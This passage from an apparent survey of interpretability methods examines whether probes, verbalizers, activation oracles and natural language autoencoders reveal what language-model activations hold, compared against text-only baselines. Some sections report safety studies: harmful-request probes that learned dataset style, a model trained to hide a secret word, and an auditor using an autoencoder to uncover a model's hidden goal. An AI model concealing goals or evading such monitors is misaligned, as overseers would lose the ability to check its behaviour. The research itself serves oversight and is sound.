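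| a, b | Y | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | c |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + c |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ + c |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ + c |

The probe needs low scores in the first two rows and high scores in the last two. But both pairs of rows have the same average score, m = c + (w₁ + w₂)/2, whatever the weights. The loss is a convex function of the score, so for a given average it is lowest when the two scores in a pair are equal. The average loss is therefore at least

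½ log₂(1 + e^m) + ½ log₂(1 + e^−m)

This is smallest at m = 0, where it is 1 bit. The best linear probe ignores both bits and always predicts a probability of ½, so H_V(Y | X) is also 1 bit and the usable information is 0. Accuracy can mislead here, because a line can put three of the four cases on the correct side, which gives 75% accuracy even though linear probes have no usable information.

Suppose the next layer computes r = ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 only when both bits are 1, and writes a + b − 2r, which is the XOR, into the residual stream. A linear probe's loss then approaches 0 as its weight on this number grows. Usable information has risen from 0 to 1 bit, while mutual information is still 1 bit. Computation can create usable information even though, by the data-processing inequality, it cannot create mutual information. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage because it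 matches the idea that a network's layers make features progressively easier to use.

This makes the choice of probe size less contentious. A linear probe measures the information that a linear function can extract from a representation, while a large nonlinear probe measures what a more powerful function can extract. Neither is the correct probe in general, but a result means little unless the researcher states which family of probes they used.

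A property may be easy to extract from a network's representations even if the network doesn't need it. In January 2024, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* reported that language models make the XOR of two features linearly decodable even where they have no obvious use for it. The post considers whether this is a by-product of some other useful computation.

### Description length

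Usable information depends on the best predictor in the family, and it makes no difference how hard that predictor is to find. If the family is large networks and data is unlimited, it comes close to mutual information again. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, add a cost for finding the predictor. Suppose Alice has a set of activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already had a probe p, she would need

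−Σ log₂ p(y_i | x_i)

bits, which is simply the probe's total loss. But Bob has no probe, so Alice's message must also enable him to get one. If the labels follow a clear pattern in the activations, a simple probe will do, or a few examples will be enough to train it.

With the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights first and then the labels. It would be wasteful to send every weight at full precision, so she describes the weights by a probability distribution β, which is wide for weights whose exact value matters little. Before they start, she and Bob agree on a prior distribution α. The total length is

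L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} Σ log₂ p_θ(y_i | x_i)

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe, and the second is the number needed to encode the labels. Training minimises their sum. Voita and Titov's method also removes units the probe doesn't need.

With the online code, Alice never sends any weights. She and Bob agree on a probe design, a random seed and a training procedure. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels without compression, which takes log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the data each time:

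L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_θi(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their activations)

Here t_i is the number of labels sent by step i, and θ_i are the weights of the probe trained on them. The code is short if the probe predicts well after training on only a few examples.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data, using the two-layer nonlinear probe that had scored poorly on selectivity. In each pair below, the first number is for real labels and the second is for control labels. Layer 0 holds ELMo's word vectors before context is added.

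| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 1, the two accuracies are less than 6 points apart, but the variational code for the random control labels is more than five times as long. Both probes started with 1,000 units in each hidden layer, and training reduced these to 55 and 35 for the real labels but only to 272 and 260 for the control labels. On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the control labels than on the real ones, and only the code lengths showed that the real task was easier. Accuracy was higher on the control labels in eight of the ten probe settings tested, while the code was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

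That is a clear improvement on accuracy, but the gap between 85 and 470 is weaker evidence about ELMo than it may seem, because Alice has to convey the random tag of every word type whatever the representation. Comparing representations on the same labels is more informative. In a separate experiment on part of speech, Voita and Titov needed 483 kilobits with ELMo's word vectors, 273 when they put layers with random weights on top of those vectors, and 209 with the trained layers. By this measure, training made the tags easier to extract, but the random layers alone accounted for about three-quarters of the reduction.

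Code length also grows without limit as labels are added, so two lengths are comparable only on the same dataset, as Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) point out in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. They prefer to measure how much information a probe has gained after N examples, which can be negative. With few examples of grammatical relations, it was positive for fastText but negative for BERT and two similar models, because their probes overfitted and did worse than a guess based on label frequencies. With plenty of English data, one of the transformers scored highest. So even for a fixed probe and task, which representation is easier to extract information from can depend on the amount of data.

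### Ease for a probe and ease for the network

A network's later layers also extract information from activations, but a property that is easy for a probe to extract may not be easy for them. The later layers may compute different kinds of functions than the probe does. Researchers also train the probe's weights to extract that property, whereas the later layers' weights come from training to predict text.

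Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, close the first gap by building the probe as a copy of one of the network's own components, the attention head, which is one of the parallel units in an attention layer. A head gives each pair of words a score, (K r_i) · (Q r_j), where r_i and r_j are the words' activations and K and Q are learned matrices. They trained new K and Q matrices so that the scores would pick out a sentence's grammatical tree. An English sentence holds about 31.2 bits of information about its tree, and the new head extracted up to 28.0 of them from BERT. It could not do this on an untrained network. A more restricted probe with K equal to Q, similar to a popular earlier design, extracted only 23 bits.

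So an attention head could extract most of the grammar. But none of BERT's own heads, with their original weights, produced scores that closely resembled grammatical trees. BERT might still spread the work over several heads. Even so, the result illustrates the second gap, because the information was available to heads with the right form to extract it, and they apparently did something else with it.

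*Model Internals Speak Volumes* compares a probe with a readout based on the network's own weights. Language models steer an agent through a grid, and the probe predicts which move the model would choose if it had to answer at that point in its reasoning. The readout, called the J-lens, multiplies an activation by the average effect that small changes at that layer have on the final layer, and converts the product into word probabilities. At layer 15 of GPT-OSS-20B, on the positions where the lens gave direction words the most probability, a linear probe scored 0.800. The lens scored 0.266 when used to name the move, and guessing would give 0.25. A trained probe can therefore extract the move easily, while the lens barely recovers it better than chance. The model may still use the information, because an average over many inputs can miss processing that depends on context, and the model does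 reach the move in the end.

Evidence from image models suggests that how easily a probe extracts information can overstate or understate how much the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies transformers that count objects in pictures and give their answer from a special summary token. By the middle layers, a linear probe on the summary token could read the count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that token's activation with one from another image changed the answer only when done in the final layers. In the early layers, the activations at the objects determined the answer, even though probes on them did badly. This makes sense if each object's activation holds only part of the count, so that a probe on one object can't read the total but later layers can add the parts up.

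Ease of extraction has been better at predicting what a network will learn next. Lovering, Jha and colleagues trained language models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021). In each of 20 datasets, a genuine feature such as subject–verb agreement always indicated the right answer, and a spurious one, such as starting with a word like "often", usually did. They compared the two features' description lengths, a measure of how easy each was to extract, and counted how many counterexamples a model had to see before it stopped relying on the spurious one. Models needed fewer counterexamples when the genuine feature was easier to extract relative to the spurious one. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, but only −0.50 for GPT-2.

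Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown the relationship to be causal. Unlike Voita and Titov, they also let all of the network's weights change while measuring description length. The correlation is therefore between a network's eventual reliance on a feature and how easily the network itself can learn that feature, which may differ from how easily a probe can read it from frozen activations.

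## What the input alone already predicts

A probe can pass a control task and still rely only on information that is easy to read from the input text. For example, a probe for harmful requests might learn that they often contain the word "bomb". This rule works on new requests, so the probe would look selective, but a keyword filter could apply the same rule without the network. To find out what the network contributes, researchers compare the probe with baselines that use an untrained network or no activations at all.

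### Untrained networks

One such baseline is the same probe on a network with random weights. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared an untrained recurrent network with networks of similar design trained on translation, language modelling and other tasks. The part-of-speech probe scored 97.0% on the best trained network and 93.8% on the untrained one. Giving each word its most common tag, without a network, scored 89.9%. For supertags, 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours, the three scores were 93.1%, 85.4% and 71.6%. The untrained network therefore closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the word-only baseline and the best trained network.

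Random layers scramble their input but don't erase it. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was recovering the neighbouring words from the activation and memorising which tags go with which combinations of words. Memorising these takes many examples, and with 1% of the probe's training data, part-of-speech accuracy on the untrained network's first layer fell to 74.5%. With the same data, guessing each word's most common tag scored 81.8%, and the best trained network scored 94.8%. They also trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from an activation, and these were more accurate on the untrained network than on any trained one. So the trained networks' lead on grammar can't come from preserving more information about the neighbouring words.

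*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) The test runs the same probe on 100 networks with random weights and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / 101

Probes for sentiment in film reviews did far better than guessing on every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better on any layer than on the random networks. This can happen because the probe took as input an average over all the words in the text, and even an average of random word vectors carries information about which words occur.

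The result also depends on which weights are random. For the coordinates of places, the paper kept the trained word vectors of a small Pythia model and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and after the random layers it was still 0.38. The trained model's final layers did significantly better. A fully random network would have been an easier baseline to beat, but some of the improvement over it would have come from geographic information already in the word vectors rather than from the layers. *No Training Required* (2019) likewise got surprisingly good sentence representations by putting random encoders on top of trained word vectors.

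*Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) uses a copy of Mistral-7B with all its parameters randomized as the control for probes that classify passages by genre. Training can make spurious cues easier to decode along with other information, so better probe performance on the trained model does not rule out reliance on spurious correlations, as the paper argues it would.

### Classifiers that see only the text

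Training a classifier on the text is a more direct check for such cues. Its inputs are usually counts of words or short sequences of words or characters (n-grams), often weighted to favor rarer ones (TF-IDF).

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares probes that separate harmful from harmless requests with a naive Bayes classifier that counts n-grams. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the datasets they had trained on, but the classifier scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. On a new set made up entirely of harmful requests, the probes labelled at least 69% of the requests harmless.

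To see what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of requests but keep the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless requests, the probes recognised 83% to 100% of them. The probes had apparently learned the style of the harmful datasets.

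A fairer test uses data whose words don't reveal the label. The prompt set XSTest pairs harmless questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with harmful ones that use the same alarming words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested probes on types of XSTest prompt that they had not trained on. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On prompts from other sources, the margin was between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. The probes seem to detect something beyond keywords, but part of what they detect is how harmful a prompt sounds.

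How much a probe outperforms a text-only classifier varies widely with the property. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a probe for sentiment reached an AUROC of 0.97, against 0.83 for TF-IDF. The paper attributes the gap to phrases like "not bad", which a classifier based on word counts misclassifies. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probes Llama 3.1 8B for the kind of capability a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time and the stronger text baselines about 62%. For sycophantic answers, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that TF-IDF came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probe on a Gemma model and within 0.03 to 0.08 on a Llama model. The paper takes the Llama margin as a sign that the activations contain structure that can't be recovered from the text, but TF-IDF uses only word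 counts, and a classifier that handled word order might close a gap that small.

### Measuring what activations add

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label. It reports the probe's accuracy minus the stronger baseline's. This subtraction can miss information when the baseline and the activations are informative about different examples.

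Suppose the most common tag for each word is right 90% of the time, and a layer represents the correct tag only for the other 10% of words. A probe on word identity scores 90%. A probe on the layer gets the exceptions right and guesses the rest, so it might score 28%. Subtracting one score from the other makes the layer look 62 points worse than the baseline, even though it represents the correct tag for every word the baseline gets wrong.

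Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline features to both probes. If B is the baseline and R the layer's activations, they compute

score of a probe on [B; R] − score of a probe on [B; 0]

where the zeros fill the places that the activations would occupy. In the example, a probe given both could score 100%, so the layer would get credit for 10 points. With log loss as the score, the difference estimates the usable information that R adds to B for a given family of probes.

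Hewitt and Liang left open whether ELMo's first layer beats its second on part of speech only because word identity is easier to read there. Conditional probing helps answer this. Subtracting the word-vector baseline gave the first layer 0.20 bits of usable information about coarse part of speech and the second 0.16, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the second layer's deficit therefore came from losing information that the word vectors already held. In RoBERTa, too, the part-of-speech information that context adds lasted into much deeper layers than subtraction had indicated. Conditional probing made no difference for named entities or sentiment.

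### Floors, ceilings and headroom

How much a probe gains over a baseline also depends on how much there was to gain. Pranjal Garg, in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore places each score between a floor and a ceiling. Let T be the property, I the full input, and O some simpler information taken from the input, which the researcher chooses in advance. Then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

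U = (R²_probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Var(T | O) is the variance in T that remains after conditioning on O, so the floor is the best possible R² from O alone. The ceiling is the best possible R² from the whole input, and no probe can exceed it because the activations are computed from that input. The headroom is the gap between the floor and the ceiling, and U is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers.

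Both reference points can be calculated exactly if the data come from a known simulation. Garg trained small transformers to combine 32 simulated studies of the same effect. The input gives each study's result and its sampling variance σᵢ². The true effect varies from study to study with variance τ², which is not in the input. The ideal weight for a study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so the network has to infer τ² from how widely the results scatter. The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights, and O was the list of sampling variances.

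On data like the training data, the probe had an R² of 0.64, with a floor of 0.01 and a ceiling of 0.82:

U = (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78

On data with much more sampling noise, the probe's R² fell to 0.40 because there was less to infer, not because the network's representation had broken down. The floor was now 0.09 and the ceiling 0.47, so U was 0.82. The activations still held about the same share of what could be inferred. Conditional probing alone would have missed this. With linear probes, the gain from adding activations to the sampling variances fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but it was 95% of the headroom in both cases.

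Headroom can vanish in two ways. Suppose T depends on O and a hidden quantity Z (here τ²), and the rest of the input, X, is evidence about Z. The law of total variance gives

headroom × Var(T) = E[Var(E[T | I] | O)]

Headroom measures how much the best prediction of T changes when X is added to O. It is small if T hardly depends on Z, because the floor is then almost as high as the ceiling. This happens here if the sampling variances are so large that adding τ² barely changes the weights. Headroom is also small if X contains little information about Z, which lowers the ceiling almost to the floor, as happens when the results are too noisy to reveal τ². In the noisier data, headroom shrank from 0.81 to 0.37, mostly because the ceiling fell. When there is no headroom, even an R² of 0.9 is no evidence that the network inferred anything about Z.

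### Four published results

Garg also computed floors for four well-known sets of probes on language models, using accuracy instead of R² for categories. The ceiling for Othello is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Nobody can calculate the ceiling for the others, so it is set to 1, which can only make a positive U smaller.

| Property | Floor | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places (R²) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
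| US places (R²) | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| New York City places (R²) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello, black/white/empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello, mine/theirs/empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

The place probes are Gurnee and Tegmark's, on the largest Llama-2 model, and the floor is a regression on the two- to four-character sequences in each name. Spelling predicts location surprisingly well, but the probes for world and US places do much better. In New York City, where names often include a borough or a number, the floor's 95% interval is 0.29 to 0.37. The largest model's score falls within that interval, and the smallest model's, 0.22, falls below it. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether the probes are reading a map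 of the city or clues in the names. Beating the spelling floor doesn't settle Gurnee and Tegmark's own worry, though, because a model that knew only each place's country could also beat it.

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. They never showed it a board, but they could decode the state of each square from its activations. Each move in Othello places a disc and flips any opposing discs trapped between it and another of the player's discs, so the board depends on the whole history of flips. Garg's strongest floor uses which player placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but doesn't simulate any flips. It is right 80% of the time, more often than the linear probe that classifies squares as black, white or empty.

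In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg relabelled the discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("theirs"). With these labels, a linear probe is almost perfect. The two sets of labels carry the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but converting one to the other is an XOR, which a linear probe can't compute. The linear probe therefore fails on the black and white labels because of the form in which the network represents the board. A nonlinear probe reaches 0.89 on the black and white labels and recovers 45% of the headroom.

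Wording alone can explain some of the results of Marks and Tegmark's truth probes, but not all. A text classifier trained and tested within a single dataset predicts truth little better than chance for most topics, but it scores 0.97 to 0.99 on the number comparisons. Its features include pairs of words such as "than seventy", so it can presumably give each number a weight that depends on its position, and learn to compare numbers from the labels. Probes trained and tested on those sentences therefore show little beyond what the text already predicts. When applied to Spanish vocabulary, however, the text classifier is at chance while the truth probes still score 0.97.

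In the fourth study, Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama-2 chat model. The probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98, and every score lies within the interval for a floor based on the words of the conversation. This leaves little room above the floor, so U is unstable, and for education one point of accuracy is enough to make it −0.24. Language models wrote the conversations under instructions to play users with these attributes, so the text contained clues by design. The scores therefore don't show whether the model represents its user.

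### How far to trust a floor

The share of the headroom that a probe recovers depends on the choice of floor. In Othello, a floor that uses only the square and the move number scores 0.62, and measured against it, the nonlinear probe for black and white recovers 72% of the headroom instead of 45%. Garg recommends choosing the floor before looking at the probe's scores and, where no single choice is obvious, reporting several that use progressively more information.

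For place names, statements and conversations, Garg's floors measure how much a classifier can learn from the text with the probe's own training data. A name's character sequences nearly always identify the name, so in principle they hold as much information as the input, and the true floor would equal the true ceiling. More data or a better classifier could raise the measured floor and lower U, and setting the ceiling to 1 already lowers U. The values in the table are rough for both reasons.

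Estimated baselines also add noise. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) looked for activations that distinguish benchmark questions a model has trained on from similar ones it hasn't seen, and subtracted an estimate of how well the text alone separates the two sets. Across random splits, this estimate varied more than the result would by chance. Accounting for this variation raised the study's only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

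### Transfer to different wording

Transfer is strong evidence because a shortcut helps on new data only if it also occurs there and predicts the same label. Sentences comparing numbers share almost no vocabulary with sentences about Spanish words, and a probe trained on the first set can't have memorised the second. In another test, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities and their negations, then tested them on negated statements about Spanish words. Text classifiers were again at chance, while the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99 on the two larger Llama-2 models.

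Two other transfers went badly. A text classifier trained on "larger than" sentences got every "smaller than" sentence wrong, because a big first number suggests that a "larger than" sentence is true but a "smaller than" sentence is false. The truth probe on the 13-billion-parameter model got 7% right, so it had probably learned much the same shortcut. On the largest model, it got 55% right. Probes trained only on cities scored 0.75 and 0.37 on the negated versions. Probes from the same model can therefore track either truth or a shortcut, depending on whether their training data separate the two.

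A probe that transfers to a second dataset may still be detecting a property other than truth that correlates with the label in both datasets. The text floor accounts only for cues that a classifier can learn from the training sentences, not for information the model itself adds, such as how plausible a statement is or whether people commonly believe it. Only data in which truth and the other property don't go together can separate them, such as Marks and Tegmark's datasets of statements whose truth and probability are negatively correlated.

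Applying a probe to a different model does even less to remove such confounds, because the prompts stay the same. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests in base models, then applied them to fine-tuned versions of those models. The probes lost almost no AUROC and still flagged harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

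## When the decoder is a language model

Training a probe takes labelled data, and each new property needs a new probe. Newer methods replace the probe with a language model, called a verbalizer, that takes activations as input and describes them in words or answers questions about them. This is more flexible, but a verbalizer has far more capacity than a probe and has its own knowledge. Suppose the target model reads the word "France", and a verbalizer given the resulting activation names Paris as the capital. The activation may have contained the capital, or it may have contained only the country, and the verbalizer added Paris from its own knowledge.

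### How a language model takes activations as input

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, use a single activation and need no training. The researcher runs the target on a text and saves the activation at the last token. They then run the verbalizer on a short prompt such as "The name of the city is", overwrite one of its activations with the saved one, and let the verbalizer complete the sentence. If the verbalizer is a copy of the target, the researcher can insert the activation unchanged. Otherwise, they first fit a linear map from the target's activations to the verbalizer's.

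Latent interpretation tuning (LIT), by Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt, inserts the target's activations for every token at one layer into the verbalizer and fine-tunes the verbalizer to interpret them. Each training example consists of activations, a question and the answer. For example, the activations might come from a conversation in which the target was told to act like a pirate, and the question might be about the assistant's tone. Barez and colleagues present this training as a remedy for a weakness of Patchscopes, which gives the verbalizer an input unlike anything in its training. They also warn that if the examples are too few or too similar, the verbalizer may memorise superficial links between activations and answers, as a probe can.

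### The same answers from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. To test whether verbalizers provide any, they started with a benchmark from earlier work. The target model reads a text that mentions, say, the United States, and the verbalizer has to name that country's currency. In five similar tasks, the verbalizer has to name things like an athlete's sport or the company behind a product.

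Their baseline was the same language model with the input text and the question but no activations. This sets a much higher text-only floor than word counts could, because the model has already learned the facts. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer, the text-only model averaged 0.64 over the six tasks, LIT 0.64 and Patchscopes 0.38. With a Ministral model, the scores were 0.68, 0.61 and 0.27. Patchscopes did worst even though the usual scoring method favours it. The researcher inserts the activation at each layer of the verbalizer in turn and counts the answer as correct if it appears in any output.

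On Llama, LIT did beat the text-only model at naming athletes' sports (0.84 to 0.76) and positions (0.66 to 0.59). But an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, so LIT may have scored higher only because it gives shorter answers.

These results show that the benchmark can't distinguish an activation that contains "dollar" from one that contains only "United States", but not that LIT ignores the activations, which were its only clue to the country.

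Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to turn activations from layer 15 back into the input text, and gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model that had no access to the activations. With activations from every token, this inversion method matched or beat LIT on four of the six tasks, and the two averages were almost identical. They also state that inversion always does better when the verbalizer, too, gets only one layer, but their results contradict this. On athletes' positions, for example, LIT scored 0.68 and inversion 0.58.

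Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost never produce the same activations, so it is not surprising that inversion works. But this means a verbalizer could do well by recovering the text from the activations and then answering as any reader would. Later papers call this text inversion.

### When target and verbalizer know different things

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, such as a country of origin and a favourite food. They fine-tuned the target, but not the verbalizer, on biographies and interviews of these people. They then gave the target prompts about these people and tested whether the verbalizer could name their attributes.

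In one version, people with names typical of a country tended to come from it and like its food. LIT got the country right 72% of the time, but the text-only model, which had never encountered these people either, got 36% by guessing from the names. When Li and colleagues shuffled these attributes among the people and retrained the target, LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned, so LIT was mostly guessing from names.

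Another version used made-up people and made-up attributes, including the names of the foods. The table shows accuracy on this version, averaged over the six attributes, depending on which model had learned the facts.

| Which model learned the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target and verbalizer | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The last two rows show the paper's most damaging result. The verbalizers did no worse when the target had no knowledge of these people, so the target's knowledge seems to have made no measurable difference.

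The individual numbers are weaker evidence. Li and colleagues write that a faithful verbalizer should score 0 when the target lacks the knowledge. But the data for the last two rows have at most ten possible answers per attribute, so a verbalizer that had learned only the list would be right about one time in ten, and Patchscopes gets many guesses. The zeros in the top row are also weaker evidence than they look, because the verbalizer would have had to produce invented words it had never seen. The activations may also have held little of the information, since a linear probe on the target averaged only 0.25. The shuffled version is a fairer test because its answers are ordinary words.

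### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained LIT-style verbalizers on about a million examples and took up this criticism directly. They add the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The training data combine questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classification, and a task in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it receives. The last task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

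All of this training used activations from the original model. Karvonen and colleagues then applied the oracles to fine-tuned copies, which had learned things that were in neither the oracle nor the prompt. Some copies had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on model internals.

They also rebuilt the shuffled test with 100 invented people. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for the full oracle. Guessing would get roughly 3% to 5%, because many attribute values were shared by only three to five people. On Claude Haiku 3.5 the oracle reached 35%, though the extra training data made no clear difference there. These results answer the strongest reading of Li and colleagues' results, because they show that a verbalizer can sometimes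 report facts that only the target has learned. But on the open models the oracle was wrong about six times out of seven, and it wasn't trained to say when it is uncertain. The targets may be partly responsible, since they answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, which tested the released oracles on Qwen3 models. In one test, the target model worked on maths problems that were either complete or lacked a necessary number. They chose 54 snippets, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in both conditions and didn't reveal which was which. The oracle gave the same verdict in both conditions for 53 of the 54 and never identified the missing information. This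 is a clean control for text inversion, but an oracle can only detect a difference that is present in the activations at those tokens, and the test doesn't establish that there is one.

Another of their tests was complicated by knowledge the oracle shared with the target. Qwen3 contains information about topics censored in China, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, but evades questions about them. An oracle made from Qwen3 could produce the information the target withheld, but it sometimes revealed more when it received no activations, apparently because the fine-tuning had loosened its own censorship.

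The oracle did better when they steered the target very slightly towards talking like a pirate. A language model that read the output did not detect the change, but the oracle did. The text was nearly identical to the unsteered version, so the oracle is very unlikely to have detected the change from the text.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reply that the scoring explains some of the poor results. Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, so their accuracy is at chance even when the probability they assign to "Yes" is informative. On a test for sycophantic reasoning, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50 but its AUROC was 0.83. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues had measured AUROC on their own sycophancy test and got only 0.60.

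Bauer and colleagues also changed the training data. They had another model split the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle received activations from the first part only. This change, along with activations from more layers and some smaller changes, raised the score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. But the oracles they trained for specific classification tasks never beat a simple linear probe.

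### Descriptions that reconstruct the activation

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need questions and answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a version in which a verbalizer describes an activation in words, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, and the paper's NLAs recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

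Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description may contain enough to identify an activation while being wrong about what it represents, so good reconstruction does not prove that a description is correct. An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* supports this. NLA training normally starts with descriptions that Claude writes after reading the text, but the experimenters had Claude write false ones. The resulting NLA recovered 68% of the variance, against 70% for a normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were false or implausible. One likely reason is that Claude still correctly quoted the last word of the text, which is the part of a description that matters most for reconstruction.

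Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their descriptions by editing them. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt that rewarded even ones. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This shows that the reconstructor turns words into directions that affect behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer described the original activation correctly, because the researchers chose the edit.

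They also tested the NLA on a model with a hidden goal, which it had learned partly from documents about a fictitious Oxford study. With the NLA, an automated auditor could uncover the goal without seeing the training data, and some of the NLA's descriptions named the study. However, the NLA was a fine-tuned copy of that model, so its weights already contained information about the study. This hardly matters to an auditor, since hidden information in the copy's weights is also in the target's. But it means the test can't show whether the activation contained the information or only prompted the verbalizer to recall it.

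Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, come closest to overturning the text-only result. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. They conclude that the model has latent knowledge that it can't report when asked.

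Another possible explanation is that the NLA learned to notice such things from the descriptions used in its initial training, which were written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model. Fine-tuning Qwen on the same descriptions, with text in place of activations, would test this. The information wasn't privileged in the everyday sense either, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone than Qwen did from the NLA's descriptions.

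### Tests that separate the two models

The clearest test uses facts that only the target has learned, with a verbalizer that comes from a copy made before the target learned them. The answers should be words the verbalizer has already learned but cannot guess from the prompt. Running the verbalizer with no activations, or with activations from a target that never learned the facts, measures how much it supplies by itself. Li and colleagues also suggest using models whose training data end at different dates, or questions that the two models answer differently. If the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably using them.

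A verbalizer's failure to mention something is poor evidence that the activations lack it. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles that, after fine-tuning on a concept, stopped reporting it in other models' activations. A linear probe could still decode the concept inside the oracle itself.

A correct description may also not help explain what the model does. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary use and tested its causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". An AI agent then had to predict, from the transcript, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Access to an activation oracle or an NLA did not improve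 its predictions. The NLA's descriptions almost always mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit changed, but for edits that did change the behaviour, they stated that one caused the other only 0.6% of the time.

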